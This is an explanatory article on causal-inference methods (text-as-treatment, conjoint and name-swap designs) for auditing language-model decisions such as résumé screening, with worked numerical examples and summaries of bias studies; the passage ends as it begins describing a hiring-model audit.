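# Text-as-treatment methods for auditing language model decisions

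## Treating a language model as a reader in an experiment

Text-as-treatment methods estimate how a feature of a text changes what its reader decides. Political scientists and economists developed them for human readers. For example, a researcher shows voters different versions of a campaign advertisement and compares how many in each group vote. Large language models now make decisions based on texts too. They screen job applications, moderate posts and refuse requests, and auditors want to know which features of the text affected those decisions.

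Suppose an employer has a model read each résumé and answer with one word, "interview" or "reject". An auditor suspects that the model favors applicants who write in a confident tone. One applicant wrote "I helped move the billing system to a new database", and the model answered "reject". The auditor wants to know whether it would have answered "interview" if the line had been "I led the move of the billing system to a new database". Employers do use models in roughly this way. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organizations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and one of its formats called for a plain "shortlist" or "reject".

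### Potential outcomes and the codebook function

A potential outcome is the decision a reader would make on seeing a particular text, whether or not the reader ever sees it. $Y_i(x)$ denotes the decision of reader $i$ on text $x$, with 1 for interview and 0 for reject. The effect of replacing résumé $x$ with résumé $x'$ is $Y_i(x') - Y_i(x)$. With a human reader, the researcher observes only one of these decisions, because a recruiter who has read the modest version cannot read the confident one afresh. Researchers therefore usually settle for an average over many readers. The average treatment effect (ATE) is $E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$, where $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ are reader $i$'s decisions with and without some treatment.

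Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, list three conditions an experiment must meet to recover this average. First, each reader's response must depend only on the treatment that reader got. This condition fails when there is interference, such as when one applicant's résumé changes the decision about another. Second, which treatment a reader gets must be unrelated to how the reader would respond. Third, every treatment must have some chance of reaching a reader. Proper random assignment secures the last two conditions but does not prevent interference.

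Every résumé is unique, and the auditor wants to measure the effect of tone rather than of one exact string of words. This requires a rule for deciding which résumés have the tone in question. Egami and colleagues call this rule the codebook function, $g$. In their example, $g$ takes a political candidate's biography and returns whether the candidate is a lawyer. A word list, a trained classifier, or a research assistant with written instructions can supply $g$. Here $g(x) = 1$ if résumé $x$ sounds confident and 0 if it does not.

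Tone is a latent treatment, meaning that the auditor can change it only by changing the words that carry it. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, looked at 51 articles with text as the treatment that two leading political science journals published from 2015 to 2019. All but one studied latent treatments. Fong and Grimmer add a second function, $h$, for everything else in the text that affects the reader and that the analyst has not coded. These are the unmeasured treatments. With $Z = g(x)$ and $B = h(x)$, the decision becomes $Y_i(Z, B)$, and the ATE of the feature is

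$$\text{ATE} = \sum_{b} \big( E[Y_i(1, b)] - E[Y_i(0, b)] \big) \Pr(B = b).$$

To find the ATE, an auditor switches the tone on and off while holding the rest of the text at some value $b$, records the change in the decision, and averages the changes over the values of $b$ in the proportions in which they occur. The result depends on those proportions. Suppose length is the only other feature that affects the decision, and that a confident tone raises the chance of an interview from 0.30 to 0.50 in short résumés but only from 0.60 to 0.62 in long ones. If 80% of the résumés are short, the ATE is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.164$. If 20% are short, it is 0.056. The model is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reports one number for "the effect of tone" should also describe the pool of résumés used to calculate it.

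The formula also requires overlap, meaning that for every $b$, some résumés must have the tone and some must lack it, or $0 < \Pr(Z = 1 \mid B = b) < 1$. If every confident résumé in the pool is long and every modest one is short, no two résumés of the same length differ in tone. Even with overlap, assigning whole texts at random does not by itself isolate tone. For example, changing "helped" to "led" makes the applicant sound more confident but also claims more responsibility.

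### Three questions that audits mix up

The auditor's question about tone concerns the effect of an input feature on a decision. Most hiring audits study this kind of effect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) paired candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. But "the effect of race" could mean several things. *PopResume* (2026) splits the effect of a protected attribute on a résumé score into a part that runs through qualifications, such as education and work experience, and a part that runs through stand-ins for the attribute, such as name and address. Swapping only the name can detect only the second part, because the qualifications stay the same.

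An employer might instead ask the model to write a paragraph about each applicant. The auditor then wants to know how an input feature affects the text the model writes, and has to turn that text into a measurement. Sometimes this is easy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) sent polite and impolite versions of the same prompt to GPT-4 Turbo and measured the length of the replies. If the auditor wants to know whether the paragraph about one applicant is less warm than the paragraph about another, the outcome needs its own codebook function. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) address this case for randomized trials in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, and they call for human labels to support any claim about how two groups of documents differ.

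The third question is how the model's text affects a person, such as a recruiter who reads the model's recommendation before deciding. The respondents are people again, so the limits of human experiments apply. There is reason to think the effect is real, since Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased model recommendations changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. But answering one question does not answer the others. A model could reject modest writers more often while recruiters overrule it, or it could give everyone the same verdict but describe some applicants in lukewarm paragraphs that lead recruiters to reject them.

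A separate line of research uses models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, so researchers must show that the model's answers track the human ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) distinguishes the human outcome, $Y$, from the model's, $Y^*$. An auditor of the résumé screener doesn't need to show that the model matches a human recruiter, because the audit is about the model's own decision.

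### What changes when the reader is a model

A model called through its programming interface normally keeps nothing from one call to the next. An auditor can therefore send the same model the modest résumé, the confident one, and a hundred other versions without the earlier ones affecting later answers. Human experiments assign texts at random because each person can see only one version. With a model, the auditor can skip random assignment and observe the effect of swapping one whole text for another in each case, though the answers may vary somewhat at random.

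Individual cases can show differences that disappear in an average. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Yet one model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the same weakened software résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar is in the Scheduled Castes and Tribes group. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues chose these pairs after seeing the scores, so some of the gaps may be due to chance, and a gap between two particular names may have nothing to do with caste.

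Separate calls also remove interference, which *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* treats as absent by construction in data from a model. This holds only if each résumé gets its own call. When Roy and colleagues put two résumés in one prompt, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, avoided the problem by scoring each résumé alone and comparing the scores afterwards. Software around the model can reintroduce interference. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns about chat interfaces with memory or saved instructions, and about intermediate software that stores a reply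 and serves it again, so that twenty apparent repetitions would be copies of one reply.

None of this lets an auditor observe the effect of a feature inside the text. Chen and Xiao built 102 fictional candidates and rewrote each résumé in four ways meant to preserve the qualifications: padding it out, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose, and scrambling the layout. An automatic check removed rewrites that altered the evidence. Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates still came out differently after a rewrite. An auditor who rewrites a résumé for tone will usually change its length and polish as well. Any resulting change in the decision is a real effect of swapping the texts, but any of these features could have caused it. A partial safeguard is to measure how much irrelevant changes affect decisions. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues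 (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, compare the effects of demographic cues with a noise floor derived from name substitutions and typing variations.

Changing one detail in a text can also lead the model to infer other, unstated changes. In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which changing a product's stated price from $5 to $8 also changed what the model inferred about competitors' prices and past prices. Its simulated customers at first bought more as the price rose. Lin presents this as a problem specific to models, though Fong and Grimmer discuss earlier work on the same problem with human respondents. Whether it undermines an audit depends on what the auditor claims. If "led" gets an applicant an interview because the model infers a bigger team, the wording did change the decision, but the auditor should not attribute the change to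 tone alone.

### Random answers from a single respondent

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Because the same résumé can get different answers at higher temperatures, its potential outcome is better described by a probability than by a fixed 0 or 1. If $p_M(x)$ is the probability that model $M$, with a given prompt and settings, answers "interview" to résumé $x$, then the effect of a swap that turns $x$ into $x'$ is $p_M(x') - p_M(x)$.

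The auditor can estimate this by repeating each call $R$ times and comparing the shares of interview answers. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_M(x)\,(1-p_M(x)) + p_M(x')\,(1-p_M(x'))}{R}}.$$

Roy and colleagues used 20 calls per résumé. With 20 calls per version and probabilities near one half, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.16, so a shift of 20 percentage points in one applicant's chances would be hard to tell from no shift. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 1,250 calls per version, which is affordable for a one-word answer.

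Researchers disagree about what a random model would have answered to a different prompt in a particular case. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the auditor can run the model on the other prompt, and that the first answer carries no information about the second. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues prefer a method that in effect holds the random draw fixed across both prompts, which favors answers close to the original. Suppose the confident résumé has a 0.6 chance of an interview and got one, and the modest version has a 0.5 chance. Under Beckers's account, the modest version would have failed with probability 0.5. With the draw held fixed, the probability is $(0.6 - 0.5)/0.6$, or one in six. The difference in interview rates is 0.1 either way, so the dispute doesn't affect an audit of averages, but it does matter to a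 rejected applicant who wants to know whether tone was the reason.

Many auditors set the temperature to 0 to remove chance, but the replies can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment that drew 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature 0 from an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. This is technically a small form of interference from other users. It should do little harm if the auditor mixes the versions over time, but more if all the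 confident résumés go out at night and all the modest ones at noon.

Some models no longer accept a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet does not support temperature, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, ignores any value a user sends. Temperature 0 also distorts the measurement. When the model gives a one-word answer, a change in that answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 appears as a complete reversal, while a change from 0.55 to 0.95 does not appear. An audit of a deployed screener should use the employer's settings, whatever they are.

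Repetition does not add respondents. Lin grants in *From Prompts to Constructs* that fresh calls with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. If an auditor tests $n$ unrelated résumé pairs with $R$ calls per version, the variance of the average effect is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{nR},$$

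where $\sigma^2_{\text{text}}$ measures how much the effect varies from one pair to the next and $\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}$ is the noise in the difference between one call on each version. More calls shrink only the second term. The texts have to be unrelated, too. The 210 résumés in Roy and colleagues' study are variants of 14 originals, so for claims about résumés in general the effective sample is probably closer to 14.

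The employer's auditor needs to test only the model that makes the decisions, but one model is not enough to support claims about language models in general. In Roy and colleagues' study, the score that best matched a model's own shortlist decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across the four models. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. He also notes that providers update models without announcement, so the same name may refer to a different model a few months later.

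### What the auditor can get access to

An auditor with query access can send texts to the model and read its answers. This allows text swaps, repeated draws, and experiments that vary several features at once. The queries should go through the employer's full set-up, including its instructions to the model, because a different prompt can produce different decisions.

An auditor who has only logs of past résumés and decisions cannot test what the model would have decided given another version of a résumé. The auditor has to compare different applicants and adjust for other differences between their résumés, since confident writers may also be better qualified. Overlap then depends on which résumés people happened to send. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that when models are compared on observed outcomes, a simple difference in averages does not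 identify the effect of sending a query to one model instead of another. It adds that outcomes may exist for only some cases.

Open weights give the auditor a copy of the model's parameters to run, which allows everything that query access does. The auditor can also compute the probability of a one-word answer directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of calls. A model that writes out its reasoning first still needs repeated runs, because its reasoning can vary and change the verdict. The model version stays fixed, and modified software can make replies exactly repeatable. In Thinking Machines' test, all 1,000 replies were identical, although the model ran more slowly. The auditor can also disable parts of the network to see whether the decision changes, which is impossible through queries alone. If the employer uses a closed model, though, an audit of an open one tests a different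 model from the one making the employer's decisions.

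## Why randomly assigning texts does not isolate one feature

Random assignment makes the readers of different texts comparable, but it does not make the texts themselves comparable. For an auditor of a model, differences between texts are the main problem, because a single model can read every text in the pool, which leaves no differences between readers to balance. Fong and Grimmer worked out what a researcher must assume about the texts for a comparison between them to measure the effect of one feature.

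### What a comparison of texts has to assume

The obvious estimate of the effect of a confident tone is the interview rate among confident résumés minus the rate among modest ones. This difference in means is

$$E[Y_i(X_i) \mid g(X_i) = 1] - E[Y_i(X_i) \mid g(X_i) = 0],$$

where $X_i$ is the text that reader $i$ gets and $g$ is the codebook function that detects the tone. It equals the ATE under four assumptions. The first two are the ordinary conditions for an experiment, no interference and proper random assignment, and separate calls to a model with a fixed prompt come close to guaranteeing both.

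The third assumption has two parts. The first is that the measured treatment $Z = g(X)$ and the unmeasured treatments $B = h(X)$ together capture everything in the text that affects the response, so two texts with the same $Z$ and $B$ get the same response on average. The second is overlap. No data can test the first part, but it is a weak requirement because $B$ can include any feature of the text.

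The fourth assumption, the most demanding, is that either $B$ is independent of $Z$, so that the other features are equally common in texts with and without the treatment, or $B$ has no effect on the average response. If neither is true, the difference in means does not equal the ATE, except in the rare case that separate errors cancel. The same condition is needed to avoid omitted-variable bias in observational studies. Fong and Grimmer show that experimenters need it too, however carefully they randomize.

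In their numerical example, the measured treatment is whether a campaign advertisement is negative, the unmeasured treatment is whether it focuses on policy, and the outcome is turnout.

| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
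| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points when the advertisement is not about policy and by 11 points when it is. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the ATE is $0.5 \times (-0.05) + 0.5 \times (-0.11) = -0.08$. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others. If a researcher shows these advertisements to randomly chosen voters, turnout is $0.75 \times 0.35 + 0.25 \times 0.39 = 0.36$ among those who see a negative one and about 0.467 among the rest. The difference in means is about $-0.107$. The additional 2.7 points arise because policy advertisements go with higher turnout and are scarcer among the negative ones. Recruiting more voters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

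The same figures can describe a résumé screen. Here the measured treatment is a modest tone, the unmeasured treatment is whether the résumé quantifies the applicant's results (such as "cut billing errors by 30%"), and the outcome is the chance of an interview. Most confident writers include such numbers, and most modest writers leave them out. Changing only the tone to modest would lower the chance of an interview by 8 percentage points on average, but an auditor who compares the modest résumés with the confident ones finds a gap of 10.7 points.

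The comparison can also produce an effect from nothing. Suppose the model ignores tone entirely and interviews 50% of applicants who report results and 40% of those who don't. Modest writers still come out 4.2 points behind. When the unmeasured feature changes the decision by the same amount $\delta$ in every text, the error is

$$\delta \, \big[ \Pr(B = 1 \mid Z = 1) - \Pr(B = 1 \mid Z = 0) \big],$$

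which here is $0.10 \times (0.25 - 0.667) = -0.042$. This is why Fong and Grimmer advise researchers to worry about features that are both common and consequential. If half the résumés are modest and 2% of all résumés have some quirk that moves the decision by 20 points, the error is at most 0.8 points, even if every résumé with the quirk falls on the same side.

An auditor has to choose which features to adjust for, because adjusting for all the rest of the text is literally impossible. Any given text either has the treatment or lacks it, so the same text never appears in both groups for comparison. The fourth assumption also cannot hold for every feature one could define. For example, moving a fifth of the résumés labelled "modest" into the other group, and a fifth of the others into the modest group, creates a new feature that correlates with modesty and appears to affect interviews. The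 auditor therefore has to choose features that are conceptually distinct from the treatment and argue about those.

The figure of $-0.107$ is still useful for some questions. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the natural effect of a feature, which includes whatever usually comes with it, from the isolated effect, which holds the distribution of everything else the same with and without the feature. An employer who wants to know whether modest applicants fare worse is asking about something like the natural effect, while an applicant deciding whether to make only the tone of a résumé bolder needs the isolated effect.

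### Aliasing and the single vignette

Social scientists usually address this problem by writing the texts instead of collecting them. A researcher writes two versions of a short scenario, or vignette, that are meant to differ only in the feature of interest. Fong and Grimmer see two weaknesses in this method.

One problem is aliasing, in which another feature of the text changes along with the treatment. An example is an experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity increase turnout. The text with the appeal also contained a call to vote and the month of the election, while the comparison text was about recycling. Coding these differences would not separate their effects from the appeal's, because with only two texts they always vary together. Auditors face the same problem when they vary an applicant's name, which can signal several things about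 the applicant at once.

The other weakness is that even a perfect edit gives only a local effect. Everything else in the vignette stays at one value $b$, so the experiment estimates $E[Y_i(1,b)] - E[Y_i(0,b)]$ for that $b$ alone. Extending the estimate to other texts requires assuming that the treatment does not interact with anything else in the text, and adding more readers does not support that assumption.

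In the 51 political science articles that Fong and Grimmer reviewed, both weaknesses were common.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Treatment possibly aliased | One text per condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

These percentages work out to 29 articles with possible aliasing and 47 with a single text per condition.

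Audits of models often have the second problem. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate fictional applicants for credit, a job and a rental, using one template for each setting. Every job applicant had eight years of relevant experience, had managed a team of 15, and had earned a strong-performer rating three years in a row. Their average rating was 94.68 out of 100, and 14.32% of the ratings were exactly 100. Black job applicants scored 1.14 points higher than White ones, but this is the effect for a strong candidate whose rating had little room to rise. The effect could be larger, smaller or reversed for a borderline candidate, where it would be more likely to change the decision.

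Other audits reduce this risk by using more texts. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests models for bias in allocating resources among appeals for help, averages its effects over 15 independently written scenarios. Its designers decided against editing real fundraising campaigns because these also vary in length, complexity and urgency. The appeals were instead written by hand and calibrated against 1.29 million real campaigns. But all 15 scenarios have the same author, so any wording habit that author brings to a particular condition could appear in all of them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses 50 cases written by clinicians and treats the case as the unit of analysis, so its margin of error reflects how much effects differ between cases.

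### Many versions of one statement

Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many texts for each condition. They demonstrated this with an experiment that tested whether Americans become more willing to support the 2019 Hong Kong protesters when they learn that the United States had made a legal commitment to Hong Kong in the Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992.

The researchers produced 100 versions of the statement about the US commitment to Hong Kong. The versions differed in their verbs and phrasing, and some named the act while others mentioned only a bill. They gave the date as 1992, 27 years ago, the administration of George H. W. Bush, or only some time ago. They described the law as protecting Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy, its right to govern itself, or a combination of these. Six other arguments, such as the bravery of the protesters and the security threat from China, also came in many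 versions. Each respondent read one of 555,660 possible texts, assembled at random from two or three arguments, and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

The commitment raised support by 5.23 points (standard error 1.74) among 1,983 respondents in December 2019, and by 2.68 points (1.23) among 2,072 respondents in October 2020. None of the six other arguments had an effect distinguishable from zero in either run. The two estimates differ by 2.55 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so chance could explain the gap. A design change might also have contributed. In the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so its effect was partly confounded with that of length. In the second run, Fong and Grimmer randomized the number of arguments separately.

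Many of the texts mentioned dates in the late 1980s or early 1990s, and a date might itself affect support. It could remind people of a time when American power was at its height, or make the commitment look either long-standing or obsolete. Because some versions had dates and others did not, the design let Fong and Grimmer examine this objection by coding the texts for dates after the experiment. Texts with dates were 24 percentage points more likely to contain the commitment in the first run and 22 points more likely in the second. Support was also higher among people who read a date, by 2.29 points (standard error 1.24) in the first run and 1.32 points (1.23) in the second. Fong and Grimmer call the first-run difference in support statistically significant, although it is less than two standard errors from zero.

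Adding dates to the regression as a precaution changed the estimated effects of the commitment to 4.74 and 2.54 points. With a single pair of vignettes, answering the objection would have required a new experiment, because the date would have been in both texts, in neither, or always in the same one.

### Factorial and conjoint designs

The Hong Kong experiment was able to estimate the effects of seven arguments at once because it randomized them separately, which is the principle behind a factorial design. A full factorial design uses every combination of the features, so five features with two values each require $2^5 = 32$ texts.

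When there are too many combinations to show them all, a researcher can draw them at random. This is the conjoint design, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, connected to the potential outcomes framework. Respondents score or choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. The usual quantity of interest is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). In the notation of Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, the AMCE of changing attribute $j$ from level $\ell_0$ to level $\ell$ is

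$$\tau_{j\ell} = E_{A_{-j} \sim \pi_{-j}} \big[ \bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j}) \big],$$

where $A_{-j}$ stands for all the other attributes, $\pi_{-j}$ is the distribution from which they come, and $\bar{Y}$ is the average response to a profile. The calculation is the same as for the ATE, except that the average runs over the other coded attributes.

If the researcher randomizes every attribute independently, the AMCE equals a simple difference in means, or a coefficient in an ordinary regression, even when the attributes interact. Independent randomization also guarantees that the fourth assumption holds for every attribute the researcher has coded, which is why none of the five conjoint studies in Fong and Grimmer's review suffered from aliasing. But all five used a single text per condition. A conjoint profile usually expresses each attribute level in one fixed phrase,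 so the effect reflects that phrase as much as the idea it expresses.

Chupilkin's audit uses a full factorial design that crosses gender, race, age, citizenship and education. Each model rated all 32 profiles ten times in each setting, for 17,280 ratings in total. In the hiring setting, a degree added 2.13 points and being a woman added 0.37. These average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are averaged over models as well as profiles, and the effects differed between models. In the credit setting, 14 of the 18 models rated Black applicants higher than White ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. An employer screens with one model, so the pooled figure may not match the effect in any model that employers use.

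The audit by Roy and colleagues covers only part of a full factorial design. For each job, they started from one baseline résumé and made seven versions that each removed a different combination of three required qualifications, and seven that each added a different combination of three preferred ones. With the baseline, this gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in total. No résumé both loses a required qualification and gains a preferred one, so the study cannot show whether extra qualifications make up for missing ones. A full factorial would have needed 64 versions per job. That might be too many for human readers, but testing a model on them would take only a few thousand more calls.

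### Which applications to average over

Like the ATE, an AMCE depends on the mix of texts the researcher chooses, here the distribution $\pi_{-j}$. Suppose a model adds 6 percentage points to a woman's chance of an interview if her experience is in nursing and subtracts 6 points if it is in engineering. An auditor who tests equal numbers of nursing and engineering résumés finds an AMCE of zero. But if 90% of an employer's applicants are engineers and 10% are nurses, the AMCE for that employer is $0.1 \times 0.06 + 0.9 \times (-0.06) = -0.048$, so women who apply there lose 4.8 percentage points on average.

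De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed gave every profile equal probability. They express the cost of doing so as a difference between two AMCEs. If $\tau(b)$ is the effect of the attribute when the others take the value $b$, then

$$\tau^{*} - \tau^{U} = \sum_b \tau(b) \big[ \Pr{}^{*}(b) - \Pr{}^{U}(b) \big],$$

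where the star marks the target population and $U$ marks the uniform distribution. The difference disappears if $\tau(b)$ is the same for every $b$. It grows when the attribute interacts strongly with others and when real profiles look unlike the uniform ones.

De la Cuesta and colleagues tested this on a study by Ono and Burden of how a candidate's gender affects voters. With profiles drawn uniformly at random, being a woman changed the chance that voters would choose a congressional candidate by $-0.09$ percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. But two thirds of the Republican candidates in that experiment were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Among 296 actual Republican legislators, de la Cuesta and colleagues could classify only one as pro-choice and two as neutral. They fitted a model to the original responses and used it to simulate an experiment with profiles drawn from real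 members of Congress. The effect of being a woman was $-1.98$ points with Republican profiles and $+5.69$ with Democratic profiles. No single attribute explained the change. For Democratic profiles, the candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of it, and the rest came from many small interactions.

An auditor therefore has to choose a population of applications before reporting an effect. For an audit of one employer's screener, the natural choice is the résumés that employer receives. A regulator comparing several screeners needs a common pool, or else differences between applicants will look like differences between models. Someone concerned with harm to a particular group could average the effect over that group's résumés, which Lin and colleagues define as the isolated effect on the treated. In the earlier résumé example, a modest tone lowers the score by an average of 8 points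 across the whole pool but by $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 11 = 6.5$ points for the applicants who write modestly.

De la Cuesta and colleagues' best option is to draw whole profiles from the real joint distribution of applicants' attributes. A researcher who knows only how common each attribute is can still draw the attributes independently at those frequencies, as long as there are no interactions among three or more attributes. A third design splits the attribute of interest evenly and takes everything else from the real population. An auditor with access to past applications can use this third design directly by sampling résumés and making two versions of each, one with the feature and one without.

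Researchers can also run a uniform experiment and reweight the results later, but this loses precision, which is expensive to recover in experiments with people. For Republican profiles, with presidential and congressional candidates combined, de la Cuesta and colleagues got a 95% interval of $-6.39$ to $0.63$ points by reweighting, compared with $-3.30$ to $-1.10$ when the simulated experiment used realistic profiles from the start. An auditor of a model can recover the lost precision by making more calls, and can publish the effect for each profile so that others can apply their own weights. But reweighting can't show how models treat profiles that the auditor didn't test, such as a job applicant with two years of experience and a mediocre review in Chupilkin's experiment.

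### What carries over to a model

Of these designs, the many-versions experiment transfers most directly to language models, because testing a model removes the limit on readers that made single vignettes standard. About 2,000 people took part in each Hong Kong run and each read one text, so nobody read most of the 555,660 possible texts. An auditor could give a model every text, both with and without the key statement.

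A rough calculation shows what the extra versions buy. Suppose the auditor writes 100 pairs of sentences, each pair making the same claim once confidently and once modestly, and inserts every pair into 50 unrelated résumés. This takes 10,000 calls. Suppose also that the effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 from one pair of wordings to another and 0.15 from one résumé to another, and that these two sources of variation simply add. Leaving aside the model's random draws, the standard error of the average effect is

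$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{100} + \frac{0.15^2}{50}} \approx 0.023.$$

With only one pair of wordings, the standard error is about 0.10, and adding résumés cannot bring it below that. Models seem sensitive enough to wording for this to matter, because Chen and Xiao's supposedly neutral rewrites changed more than a quarter of the comparisons between candidates.

Cheap model calls also tempt researchers to keep collecting data until an effect appears. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and checking them repeatedly raises the rate of false positives. Molitor and colleagues adapt a method for conjoint experiments whose intervals remain valid, at least approximately in large samples, however often researchers check them. In the settings they examined, the method often allowed data collection to stop early and saved more than 25% of the sample on average. It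 counts independent respondents, so an auditor of one model would have to count unrelated résumés instead.

Using many versions of a text does not identify the confounder. Fong and Grimmer had the data to adjust for dates, but someone first had to think that dates might matter. Unlike other observational researchers, those who work with texts have every possible confounder in the text and can code it later. This also applies to audits of models if the auditor keeps the full prompt. Adjustment fails, however, if the confounder never varies within a condition. If all 100 confident sentences are longer than all 100 modest ones, the auditor cannot separate the effects of tone and length, and writing another thousand sentences in the same way would not help.

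That outcome is likely when a model writes the versions. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) compared profane comments from a corpus of 21,630 Reddit and Gab comments with clean, AI-generated controls. The two groups still differed substantially in features other than those the researchers wanted to vary. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues generated texts by adjusting a model's internal activations to strengthen one concept. They warn that such steering is rarely "surgical" and will probably shift correlated features too. Both papers propose statistical corrections, some of which use embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), but these also need overlap. An auditor who uses generated versions should at least compare the two sets on length, vocabulary and stated facts before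 sending them to the screener.

But adjusting for every difference between the two sets would be a mistake. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that the treatment causes. Negative advertisements usually have a negative tone, so comparing negative and positive advertisements with the same tone removes part of what makes an advertisement negative. Similarly, writing a résumé in a confident tone leads to assertive verbs such as "led" and "built". Suppose switching to a confident tone raises the chance of an interview by 10 percentage points, and 7 of those points come through the verbs. An auditor who adjusts for assertive verbs will report an effect of 3 points.

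Whether the verbs are a confounder or part of the treatment depends on what the auditor means by a confident tone. The auditor cannot tell from the data, because the correlation between verbs and tone looks the same in both cases. An auditor who regards the extra responsibility implied by "led" as a separate qualification has good reason to adjust for it. But a vendor that wants a small effect can abuse this choice by adding adjustments until it gets one.

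Some features can occur only when the treatment is present. For example, a résumé can explain a career break only if it mentions one. Fong and Grimmer say the researcher can either measure such a feature and adjust for it, or include it in the definition of the treatment and average over it. An audit of how a screener treats career breaks could report separate effects for explained and unexplained breaks, or one effect for breaks as applicants usually describe them. The auditor should choose the definition before seeing the results and state it next to the estimate.

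## Name-swap experiments in hiring

An applicant's name is one of the few parts of a résumé that an auditor can change without altering the length, polish or stated qualifications. Swapping names therefore avoids most of the confounders in experiments on tone. Economists call this a correspondence experiment. The researcher sends decision makers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, and compares the replies.

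### Experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one in each pair a distinctively Black name. They started with names that were much more common in one racial group than the other among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked 30 people about each name and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not recognize as Black.

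Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. The increase for Black names could easily be due to chance.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,600 applications to 108 large companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and sent up to eight applications per job. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. With so many applications per company, they could also estimate the gap at each one. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%, they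 identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names.

In their experiment, men and women received about the same number of contacts overall, but this average can mislead because some companies favored men and others favored women. The gap in contact rates between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

### The same test on models

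In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) provided an early template for testing models. They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews.

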